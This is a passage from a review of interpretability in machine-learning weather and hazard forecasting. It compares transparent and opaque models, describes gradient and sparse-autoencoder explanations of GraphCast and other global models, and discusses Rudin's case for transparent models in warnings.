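| Gaussian approximation | 0.286 | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| Intrinsically interpretable network | 0.287 | 0.291 | 0.241 | 0.22 |
| Scattering network | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| Convolutional network | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With 800 years of data, the convolutional network did no better than the scattering network. Its error across all temperatures was only about 3% lower than the linear regression's. The small network in the second model added almost nothing, which suggests that the relationship between the weighted sum and the temperature was close to linear.

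With 80 years of data, the linear regression was clearly the best. Lovo and colleagues think this is mainly because its weights come from a single calculation, whereas the other models adjust theirs in many small steps and can start to fit chance patterns. To check, they built a version of the scattering network that also computes the weights for μ in one step and takes its constant σ from the Gaussian approximation. This version scored a few percentage points higher than the linear regression, so the ripples were useful even with little data when the weights were computed in one step.

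*Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) recommends ranking atmospheric models by both error and complexity, then asking why each step up in complexity improves the forecast. It measures complexity mainly by the number of trainable parameters and the number of inputs. However, the number of parameters is a poor measure of transparency. The scattering network has the fewest trainable parameters of the four heatwave models, but a person would find the regression's single map of pressure weights easier to read than the scattering network's 25.

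### Where the extra skill came from

Lovo and colleagues also examined what the convolutional network had learned that the linear regression had not. They first searched for the input maps that would make the network forecast the most heat. Without constraints, the search produced noisy maps and unrealistic temperatures. With limits on the maps' size and roughness, the average forecast was still 11.5°C above normal, higher than anything in the simulation. These maps looked much like the regression's weights.

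They then applied expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that uses many reference inputs from the training data, to the convolutional network. For each forecast, they compared the resulting map with the exact contributions in the linear regression, and the average correlation was 0.84. The post-hoc maps highlighted the anticyclone over France and pressure patterns over the Atlantic, which made physical sense. But the regression already used these features, so those features couldn't explain the network's extra skill. The researchers say they would have been happy with these explanations if they had looked only at the convolutional network.

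In a further search, the team held the regression's forecast fixed while increasing the network's. They found an anticyclone over the Norwegian Sea and a contrast in soil moisture between north-eastern and south-western France, but these patterns varied too much between searches to support firm conclusions.

The scattering network's score across all temperatures fell from 0.310 to 0.286, the same as the regression's, when the team removed the ripples and kept only the blurred pressure map and the soil moisture. The extra skill therefore came from pressure features too small to show on the blurred map. The network's weights showed the location, width and direction of these features. Over the eastern Atlantic, ripples about 400 km across made a heatwave more likely if the pressure alternated from north to south, and less likely if it alternated from east to west. The team has not yet explained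 this difference.

Ripples supplied about 35% of the total size of the contributions to the scattering network's forecasts, but this figure doesn't measure their share of the skill. In the test with the blurred map, most of the skill remained without the ripples.

The scattering network has an advantage partly because its wavelets separated widths and directions, while the post-hoc methods showed only which places mattered. Lovo and colleagues mention a post-hoc method that separates scales in an opaque model, but they used the scattering network to investigate scales instead. A scale-based explanation of the convolutional network might have found the same ripples. But equal scores do not prove that the convolutional network relies on those ripples, since two models can reach the same skill in different ways.

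The experiment was also easier than real forecasting. The simulation had a stable climate, with prescribed sea temperatures and greenhouse gases, so the models were not tested on a warming climate. The lead time was zero, so the two-week period began on the day of the input maps, and a heatwave already under way counted as a case to forecast. The 5% threshold includes many events far from record-breaking. Lovo and colleagues add that this problem is only moderately nonlinear, and that opaque networks could have a larger advantage on other problems.

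### Does the wildfire study measure the price of transparency?

The wildfire experiment by Vu and colleagues appears to show a much larger loss of accuracy with a transparent model. On 4,107 test cases from the Mediterranean, a Transformer was right 87.53% of the time and an LSTM 87.00%, compared with 77.23% for a random forest and 75.00% for XGBoost. Vu and colleagues class random forests as intrinsically interpretable, so the apparent loss is about ten percentage points.

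But both tree models combine 100 trees, so nobody can see directly how they produce a forecast. The study included no logistic regression, additive model or single shallow tree. Because it compared only opaque models, it can't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing a transparent one.

The gap between the networks and the trees may also have other causes. The tree models' reported settings are the software's defaults, while each network had its own learning rate and other training settings. The networks are designed to read a sequence of days, but the tree models apparently treated each input on each day as a separate column. A developer could have given the tree models summaries instead, such as the total rain over the past week.

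Vu and colleagues' second dataset, from California, included summaries of this kind for rain and wind over seven days. The Transformer's accuracy was 78.71% and the random forest's was 76.31%, a difference of about six of the 250 test cases. The LSTM's rank is unclear because the paper gives its accuracy as 76.80% in a table but 73.49% in the text, which would put it below the random forest. The summaries may have helped the trees, but the networks also had far fewer cases to learn from, 998 instead of 19,353.

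The researchers also retrained the Transformer on subsets of the 24 Mediterranean inputs, chosen by their SHAP scores.

| Number of inputs | Accuracy with the highest-scoring inputs | Accuracy with the lowest-scoring inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.99% | 73.90% |
| 10 | 83.86% | 80.11% |
| 20 | 86.83% | 85.63% |
| All 24 | 87.16% | 87.16% |

The ranking was useful, since the ten highest-scoring inputs gave better forecasts than the ten lowest. But even with the ten lowest, the Transformer did better than the random forest did with all 24. Evidently the inputs contain overlapping information about fire risk, and the forest did not do worse for lack of information. The Transformer also reached 81% with only five inputs. It is still opaque with so few, but the result makes a short transparent model worth trying.

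Vu and colleagues limited their SHAP analysis to fires that the model had predicted correctly, to make the results consistent and reliable. This leaves out the missed fires and false alarms, which a forecaster would most want to understand. It may also distort the ranking of inputs, because an input that mainly helps the model recognise safe days could get a low score when the analysis contains no safe days. This might partly explain why the lowest-scoring inputs still worked fairly well.

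### Storms, floods and drought

*A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (2024) includes a simple regression. Its models detect tornadoes in radar images rather than forecast them. Logistic regression and a random forest used measurements that researchers designed, such as the strength of rotation, while a convolutional network used the raw radar images. The ranking score, also used for the typhoon models, measures how well a model separates tornadoes from other cases. The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

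| Model | Input | Ranking score | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Designed measurements | 0.850 | 0.267 |
| Random forest | Designed measurements | 0.856 | 0.307 |
| Convolutional network | Raw radar images | 0.874 | 0.338 |

The opaque models scored higher in the table, apparently for two reasons. Given the same measurements, the forest improved the critical success index by 0.04, probably by using combinations that a weighted sum can't represent. The convolutional network added another 0.03, and at least part of that may come from details that the designed measurements left out. An additive model with pair terms might have achieved some of the forest's improvement.

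The opaque model also did better in the typhoon comparison by Li, Jin and colleagues. Their deep-learning ensemble had nearly twice the Brier skill score of the published scoring rule, which did better than the discriminant analyses.

For *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues built an explainable boosting machine to find overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above severe thunderstorms. It uses three features of satellite images: brightness, texture and infrared temperature. They say it is less accurate than more complex approaches, but their scores don't measure by how much, because they had no labels for overshooting tops. They instead trained and scored the model on labels for all strong convection, which covers a much larger area.

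However, the study shows one way transparency can improve a model. The curve for brightness had an odd spike that made some dark areas count as evidence of a storm. The team traced the spike to small, low clouds and dark areas, and flattened that part of the curve without retraining the model. They also changed the curve for texture. Together the edits raised the share of convection detected from 7% to 14% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 52% to 49%. Lowering the original model's decision threshold would also have increased detections, so these figures alone don't prove that the edits improved how the model identifies convection.

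Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should weigh a small loss of average accuracy against a lower risk of catastrophic errors in unusual weather. The argument is reasonable for extremes, but the comparisons described here mostly report average scores. Testing it would require forecasts of weather outside the range of the training data.

For floods, the readable model by Levinkopf and colleagues can't settle the question, because its score measures how well it imitates an LSTM.

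Persistence is a very simple, transparent way to forecast drought: it repeats the latest value. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence* (Ahnaf and Sarkar, 2026) compared it with XGBoost and four deep networks for drought in Bangladesh. The models forecast an index of rainfall minus potential evaporation, accumulated over 3, 6 or 12 months. One month ahead, the best network had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.595 for the three-month index, against 0.315 for persistence. For the 12-month index, the best network scored 0.872 and persistence 0.850, a difference that could be due to chance, while XGBoost scored lower than persistence.

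Persistence is a weak baseline for the three-month index, because rainfall is already known for two of the three months in next month's value. A linear regression could use the rain in those two months directly. In Ahnaf and Sarkar's data, the two months' rainfall has correlations of 0.51 and 0.54 with next month's index. If rainfall anomalies in the two months are unrelated, a regression on them would explain about 0.51² + 0.54² = 55% of the variance, close to the best network's result. This is a rough estimate, since the correlations come from the whole record, not just the test years. But it suggests that much of the network's advantage over persistence may come from adding up the two known months of rain.

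A forecast with a high skill score can also be useless. For the three-month index three months ahead, XGBoost had the study's highest skill against persistence, 0.439, but detected none of the 119 drought months. The index's latest value is almost no help in predicting its value three months later. If the two values are unrelated, persistence has an average squared error of twice the index's variance, while a forecast of normal conditions every month has an error equal to the variance. That constant forecast would have a skill of about 0.5 without ever predicting a drought.

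### What decides the size of the gap

Sample size has the clearest effect. When Lovo and colleagues cut the data from 800 years to 80, the linear regression's score for the hottest 5% fell by about 0.03 and the convolutional network's by about 0.09. Observational records contain only a few decades of consistent weather data, in which the rarest events appear a handful of times. Developers can train on simulations to get more cases, as Gordillo did with the prototype network for Alaska, but a complex model may then learn the simulation's errors too.

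The accuracy gap also depends on whether people can turn raw maps into useful predictors before training. In tornado detection, the network that read the raw images did best. In the heatwave study, fixed wavelets extracted the fine detail well enough for a weighted sum to match the convolutional network. Opaque networks are therefore most attractive when nobody yet knows which features matter. Once researchers know them, they can try to build them into a transparent model, though this takes time and expertise.

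The accuracy gap should narrow at longer lead times, because more of the outcome depends on chance and a complex model has less to learn. In the drought data, the correlation between the three-month index and earlier rainfall drops abruptly, from 0.54 for rainfall two months earlier to 0.06 for rainfall three months earlier. Beyond two months, recent rain gives complex and simple models equally little information.

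There is less direct evidence that the gap narrows at longer lead times. The heatwave comparison used a lead time of zero, the wildfire models forecast one day ahead, and the tornado models made no forecast. Ahnaf and Sarkar varied the lead time, but included no transparent model other than persistence. Running the four heatwave models one, two and three weeks ahead would be a much better test, and would also show whether the Atlantic ripples still help before the heatwave begins.

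## How are global AI weather models explained?

Global AI weather models such as GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS have no steps that a person can interpret directly, so researchers explain them almost entirely after training. Some researchers use gradients to trace a forecast back to its starting state. Others search the network's internal values for patterns that match recognisable weather, then change those values and rerun the forecast. A few models keep some physical equations, which makes them partly transparent.

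### Why the explanations come after training

GraphCast, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. The full version has a quarter-degree grid and 37 pressure levels, so each state includes about 38 million values for temperature alone. Even a linear regression would be unreadable at that size, because linking every temperature value to every temperature value six hours later would require about 1.5 quadrillion coefficients.

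GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, and later steps start from its own output. Someone explaining a storm predicted for Thursday can either treat Wednesday's forecast as the input, which leaves that forecast unexplained, or trace the storm back through every step to the starting state. Higgs and colleagues point out that errors passed from step to step can affect explanations as well as forecasts.

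The number of inputs also limits the choice of method. In *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues studied a regional model on a 512-by-640 grid. They ruled out SHAP because it needs too much computation, and used gradients to map where wind affected forecast rain. The maps were hard to interpret because they varied sharply from one grid point to the next, and averaging over many slightly altered inputs only blurred this noise. By the fifth step, the gradients had also spread over a much wider area. Some of this spread is physically correct, because distant weather has more time to arrive.

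The team drew an ellipse around the area with most of the influence to make the pattern clearer. For a forecast one step ahead in Paris, the ellipse for wind at 250 hPa, high in the atmosphere, was almost four times as large as the one for wind near the ground, which fits the broader reach of upper-level weather.

### Cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI model's gradients with the adjoint of a physics-based model for Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. The AI model, SFNO, forecast the storm well. The researchers chose to explain its 36-hour forecast of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. An earlier study had used the adjoint of the physics-based model, COAMPS, to calculate the sensitivity of almost the same quantity.

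Both methods picked out a narrow filament of moisture, about 40 km wide in the physical model, inside a long band of moist air west of Portugal. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the wind. The maps for north–south wind also shared an S-shaped pattern. The AI model's sensitivity to the height of pressure surfaces moved west as the lead time grew from 24 to 48 hours, which makes sense because the weather there travels east.

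The AI model's maps were coarser, and a sensitivity to humidity high in the atmosphere was the one feature with no known physical basis. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that this is a spurious correlation or noise.

They then changed the AI model's starting state in the direction of the gradients, by amounts similar to the usual uncertainty in that state, and reran the model. After 36 hours, the kinetic energy had changed by 15–50 m²/s² in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the changes to the starting state had almost the opposite effect. These results are good evidence that the gradients were faithful to the AI model. The evidence that the model had learned the right physics comes from a purely qualitative comparison with COAMPS. The two models started from different data and used different measures of moisture, so the comparison could show a similar pattern but not whether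 moisture had the right amount of influence in the AI model.

### Why did GraphCast look worse?

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found more serious problems in GraphCast. They chose a point in the core of a jet stream on 1 January 2022 and calculated how the temperature there at 06:00 depended on the atmosphere at midnight. They compared the results with those from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model.

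In MPAS-A, the temperature at the point depended on temperatures upstream, in a wave pattern. In GraphCast, it depended strongly on the temperature at the point itself but not on temperatures upstream. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind had an upstream pattern similar to MPAS-A's but noisier, and its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong. When the team changed the wind at the point, GraphCast still had a strong disturbance there six hours later, but MPAS-A did not.

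The odd sensitivities probably come from the model itself rather than a programming error. The forward and backward calculations have to satisfy an exact mathematical identity, and in GraphCast the two sides agreed to 15 digits.

| | Xynthia study | Jet-stream study |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | SFNO | GraphCast, with a shorter look at NeuralGCM |
| Forecast quantity | Kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay | Temperature at one point |
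| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Physical reference | COAMPS, including moist processes | MPAS-A, without convection or radiation in its adjoint |

Several of these differences could explain the disagreement. A quantity that covers a region averages out some of the noise at single points, and the lead time may also matter. GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state, so each input value passes through to the same place in the output unless the predicted change cancels it. In real weather, neighbouring points vary together, so training does little to teach a network what happens to an isolated spike. This could produce the sensitivity at the point itself, although neither study tested it.

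The tenfold figure for humidity is also weaker evidence against GraphCast than it seems, because the physical reference may be too low. Moisture affects wind and temperature partly through condensation and convection. GraphCast's gradients include those effects, but the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem.

The most useful next experiment would be to calculate GraphCast's gradients for Xynthia and SFNO's for the jet stream. A numerical score would also help. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) compares networks with an adjoint using both cosine similarity and relative error. A network with the right pattern but every sensitivity ten times too large would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative error of 900%.

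Another way to test the learned links between variables is to insert correct values of one variable and see whether the others improve. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) did this with four AI models. Inserting correct winds or pressure-surface heights improved GraphCast's other fields. But inserting correct temperatures at all 37 levels every six hours from day 30 made the forecast break down, and by day 60 it had a wind of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Although a forecast that long is far outside normal use, the result shows that correct information about one variable can make the rest of the forecast worse.

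### Correcting the starting state

If the gradient shows how the forecast error depends on the starting state, a developer can use it to correct that state:

new starting state = old starting state − step size × ∂(forecast error)/∂(starting state)

The gradients change with the state, so the developer has to rerun the forecast and recalculate them after each correction. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) applied this approach to 732 GraphCast forecasts. The corrections cut the average ten-day error by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 30 days. The approach can't be used to predict future weather because calculating the error requires knowing the weather that followed.

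Many of the corrections seem to offset faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the original starting states. When the experimenters gave the corrected states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by 21% at most, compared with 86% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather has errors of its own that no starting state can remove, but these probably don't explain the whole gap.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, used gradients to make small adjustments to GraphCast's weights while leaving the starting state unchanged. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state does. If a forecast storm is too weak, and either adding moisture to the starting state or adjusting the weights would fix it, the gradients alone can't show whether the observations or the model caused the error.

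They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast improved about as much as before. A correction that helps two separately trained models is more likely to describe the real atmosphere. The check is weaker if the models share a fault, which is possible because both learned from ERA5.

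### A model trained on observations

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements instead of ERA5. Each input is a measurement from a specific instrument, time and place, so the model's gradients show which measurements a forecast depends on. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) tracks how these gradients changed during training for a 12-hour temperature forecast at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the forecast was only weakly sensitive to satellite measurements. By the end, it was most sensitive to those taken west of the island, where its weather usually comes from.

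Laloyaux and colleagues also explained GraphDOP's forecasts of a storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022, after Hurricane Martin had turned into an intense Atlantic low. The 24-hour forecast of surface pressure depended most on satellite measurements of water vapour just west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. The two-day and three-day forecasts depended on measurements further west, around several low-pressure systems. They suggest that GraphDOP uses the movement of water vapour to track these systems, but call such interpretations "arguably speculations". They did not compare GraphDOP's gradients with a physical adjoint.

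The same team used a method that weather centres developed to measure how much observations reduce forecast errors. Suppose the starting temperature is 10°C without an observation and 11°C with it, and the model multiplies the starting value by 1.2. The forecasts are 12°C and 13.2°C. If the actual temperature turns out to be 14°C, the squared error falls from 4 to 0.64. The method estimates this change from the gradients at the two starting values:

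(11 − 10) × [1.2 × (12 − 14) + 1.2 × (13.2 − 14)] = −3.36

With many observations, the same calculation gives each one a share of the total. It is a version of integrated gradients that computes the gradient only at the two ends of the path and explains the forecast's error instead of the forecast. It is exact here because the model is linear, but only approximate for a neural network. Laloyaux and colleagues use it to conclude that GraphDOP combines satellite and conventional measurements.

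### Finding features inside the network

Gradients connect inputs to outputs but don't show what happens in between. GraphCast converts the weather map into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on an internal mesh and updates them in 16 layers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses it for many kinds of weather. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list.

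MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast on four decades of ERA5 data and recorded the numbers at layer 8. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on these records. For each mesh point, its encoder calculates a strength *a* for every feature, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list of numbers, *v*:

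v ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Here *b* is a constant list, and each *d* is a list of 512 numbers that defines one feature. Training adjusts the encoder, *b* and the features to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals.

An example with two internal numbers shows why the limit on active features matters. Suppose the numbers are (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the available features are "cyclone" (0.6, 0.8), "dry air" (1, 0) and "night" (0, 1). The autoencoder could reproduce the numbers with 3 of "dry air" and 4 of "night", or with 5 of "cyclone". If only one feature can be active, only "cyclone" reproduces both numbers. Someone who looked at the first number alone could not tell a cyclone from dry air, because both features raise it.

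The autoencoder's features come without labels, so MacMillan and Ouellette compared each one with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best match, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the feature's active points that lie in cyclones with the share of cyclone points where the feature is active. The best single number inside the weather model scored 0.01. Feature 3243 also followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

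Other features matched atmospheric rivers, daily heating and rainfall patterns. Two rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not an input to GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice, but stress that they found only a correlation. Polar temperatures follow a similar yearly cycle, so a better test would be whether the features also match years with unusually little ice. As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles alone do not show that GraphCast has learned anything.

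In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) looked for features in SONNY, a much smaller model. In a standard autoencoder, the same fixed rule sets the strength of every feature. Cheon let each feature learn its own curve, so a feature could stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise sharply in an extreme. One feature was concentrated over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record-breaking heatwave. The closest match from a standard autoencoder was centred over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both autoencoders found a feature within 3 degrees of the storm's centre. The learned curves helped with one of the two events, which is weak support for Cheon's claim that they are essential.

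### Is there one cyclone feature?

In a study of 205 cyclones in GraphCast, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found information about a storm's position spread unevenly over many features, rather than stored in one place as a name like "the cyclone feature" suggests. The spread was equivalent to about 18 features matching the position equally well. For the shape of the pressure field, the equivalent number was about 60.

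They also trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting weights. Each learned a different set of features, and the F1 score of the best match for storm position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The broad arrangement was similar each time, with several features involved and some carrying both position and pressure. An explanation that names a single feature therefore depends partly on which autoencoder the researcher trained, so the broad arrangement is a safer basis for conclusions about GraphCast.

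Some features have no meteorological meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette found several that stay attached to parts of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, and called them spurious. But Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, found that removing one of them raised the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19% after two days, while removing a feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. An explanation that mentioned only the features meteorologists recognise would leave out part of what makes the forecast accurate.

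### Does changing a feature change the storm?

To test whether feature 3243 affects the forecast or only tracks hurricanes, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing the strength lowered the storm's central pressure and sped up its winds, while decreasing it weakened the storm. An increase of 50% made the storm grow out of control. With smaller changes, the storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land.

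The altered storms also remained physically consistent in an important way. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the effects of the curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v

Here *Z* is the height of a pressure surface, *r* is the distance from the eye, *v* is the wind speed around it, *g* is gravity and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. When the researchers changed the feature moderately, wind and pressure changed together so that this balance held. They caution that GraphCast's later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change, so the balance does not prove that the feature itself represents a complete hurricane.

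Gu and Last changed two other features in forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening storms. One feature is associated with convection and the other with rotation near the surface. They scaled only the part of a feature's strength above its normal level for the place and season:

new strength = old strength + (α − 1) × excess over normal

If the strength is 8 and the normal level is 2, then α = 0 reduces it to 2 and α = 2 raises it to 14. Removing the excess weakened the forecast storms by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Removing it from unrelated features that were active about as often changed the storms by less than 0.1 hPa. This control makes the result more convincing than the experiment with Ida alone, because it shows that not just any change would have weakened the storms this much.

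GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the features. With the best value of α for each storm, the median error in central pressure fell by 51% for convection and 42% for rotation. But a forecaster can't know the best value in advance. The table shows the results when Gu and Last chose α for each storm using only the other six.

| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
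|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature strengthened | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature strengthened | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other six storms subtracted | 2.3 hPa |

A simple statistical correction did slightly better than changing either feature. The errors are also relative to ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how GraphCast works than of how to improve its forecasts.

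When Cheon changed features in SONNY, the forecast temperature changed by up to 3°C, mainly where the features were active. The features therefore affect the forecast, but a change in temperature is weaker evidence about a typhoon than a change in its pressure or wind.

### GeoXplain and maps for users

Most of these experiments require programming and powerful computers. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name that displays explanations on an interactive map or globe. Its first version works with Aurora, a global model from Microsoft. The user chooses a forecast quantity, a place and a time, and the software calculates the explanation on a graphics processor. It offers four methods, including saliency, integrated gradients and RISE, a form of occlusion that hides random parts of the input.

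The developers demonstrate it on a forecast of humid air about 1,500 m above sea level near Zurich in July 2024. Integrated gradients attributed some of the humidity to temperatures south-east of the city and assigned a negative contribution to temperatures near Lyon. RISE highlighted similar areas. For later forecast steps, the influence moved upstream to western France and northern Spain, and a wind map in the same view showed air flowing from there towards Zurich. The display makes it easy to judge whether an explanation is physically plausible, but Koprolin and colleagues warn that agreement between such maps is not enough evidence of a physical mechanism.

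The developers also ran two checks on the calculations. In most cases, the integrated gradients added up to within about 1% of the correct total. When they replaced Aurora's weights with random ones, the patterns disappeared, as expected. The developers have not yet tested whether the tool helps meteorologists.

### Hybrid models

NeuralGCM replaces only part of a physics-based model with a neural network. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a physical core, which solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air, and a network that supplies the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. At each step, the model adds the two:

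rate of change = physical core + neural network

If the temperature over Madrid rises by 0.9°C in an hour, a developer could print the two terms and find that the core added 1.4°C by bringing in warm air and the network subtracted 0.5°C. These terms together account for the whole change, and a meteorologist can check the core's equations. But the network's −0.5°C can't be broken down in the same way, and it might represent radiation, evaporating rain or a correction for errors in the core. Learned encoders and decoders, which convert data into the model's own coordinates and back, add further steps that nobody can interpret.

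The separation also becomes less useful as the forecast goes on, because the network's output changes the state the core receives at the next step. After a few days, the core's contribution reflects many earlier network outputs. For a thunderstorm or heavy rain, much of what a forecaster would want to understand happens inside the opaque network.

Tian and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's gradients show upstream sensitivities like those of MPAS-A, and they credit this to the model's physical core. They also found noise in the gradients at several heights, especially for temperature, which they think probably comes from the neural network. Because NeuralGCM combines these two distinct parts, they could identify a likely source of the noise, which GraphCast's design does not allow.

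Weather services currently combine physics and AI differently. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, compare forecasts from 11 institutions, and all the hybrids among them use a method called spectral nudging. A physics-based model makes the forecast, but at each step the software pulls its large-scale patterns towards those of an AI forecast:

rate of change = physical model + (AI value − current value) / τ

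A larger time constant τ makes the nudging weaker. If the large-scale temperature is −20°C in the physical model and −18°C in the AI forecast, and τ is 12 hours, the nudging warms the physical model by about 0.17°C an hour. The physical model still produces the local detail, including extremes that AI models tend to smooth out.

Nudging almost reverses the arrangement in NeuralGCM, where equations govern the large-scale flow and a neural network handles the small scales. In a nudged model, the opaque AI forecast steers the large-scale flow. A forecaster can map the nudging term to see where the AI forecast moved a storm or strengthened an anticyclone, but would still need a post-hoc method to find out why the AI model made that forecast.

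## Does a trustworthy warning need an explanation?

A weather service that bases a warning on an opaque AI model needs a reason to rely on the model, and people disagree about whether that reason has to be an explanation.

*Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) defines trust as how much someone relies on something when the outcome is uncertain, and trustworthiness as an assessment of whether they should. A forecaster can therefore trust a poor model or distrust a good one. *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers can't build trustworthiness entirely into a system or completely guarantee it.

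### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that decisions with serious effects on people's lives should rest on transparent models. Most of her examples come from criminal justice and medicine, but the pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe are close to weather forecasting.

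The central argument, made by Rudin, is that an explanation simpler than a black-box model must differ from it in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin concludes that the user can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either.

Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin describes models that use age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the model never uses. Similarly, a surrogate for a flood model might reproduce most of its warnings from the month of the year, even though the model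 uses soil moisture.

An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows an image classifier whose attention maps highlight nearly the same pixels as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, which hides this problem.

Two further objections concern the people who use the model. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves without knowing how much it should change the score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Adding an explanation means that anyone looking for a fault has two models to check.

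### Does the argument hold for weather?

A tornado or flood warning is plainly a high-stakes decision. The other premises fit weather less neatly.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is true of surrogates, which stand in for the whole model, but not of every explanation. Saliency is the network's exact derivative, and if a developer removes some moisture and reruns the model, the change in the forecast is the model's actual response. Explanations like these are accurate but incomplete, and they can mislead a forecaster who takes one as the whole reason for a forecast.

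The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model is weaker, because it assumes that the user has no other evidence about the model. Courts often have little, since a new arrest may come years later and a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done. A weather service can score every forecast within days, because the weather can be observed whether or not anyone issued a warning. Users can therefore have good reason to trust a model without any explanation, at least for the kinds of weather that happen often enough to test it.

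Rudin's point about outside information applies to hazard models. Suppose a forecaster knows that a fire last summer burned the slopes above a town, so rain will run off them faster, but the flood model has no input for burned ground. The forecaster can spot the omission from a list of the inputs, but deciding how much to raise the risk is harder. With an additive model, the forecaster could look up how much bare or rocky ground adds to the predicted risk and use that as a rough guide, which isn't possible with an opaque model. If the new information is about something the model already uses, such as a balloon measurement of moister air, the forecaster can change the input and rerun even an opaque model.

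Typing errors matter less, since most weather data arrive automatically. But a fault in an automated process can affect thousands of cases at once, as the missing temperatures in the Mediterranean wildfire data nearly did. A model with ten inputs is much easier to check for such faults than one with millions.

Rudin's advice to use a transparent model assumes that one exists for the task. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but had not found such a task in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Forecasting the whole atmosphere may well be one. The advice is much easier to follow for a hazard model with a short list of meaningful inputs, and developers who choose an opaque model there should have to show what advantage it offers.

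### Explanations as a way to find faults

The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that they can help developers find problems in a model, even if they are right only 90% of the time and so can't serve as a guarantee. If an explanation suggests that the model relies on something odd, a developer can inspect the data or change the input and rerun the model. Checking an explanation that turns out to be wrong wastes only an afternoon.

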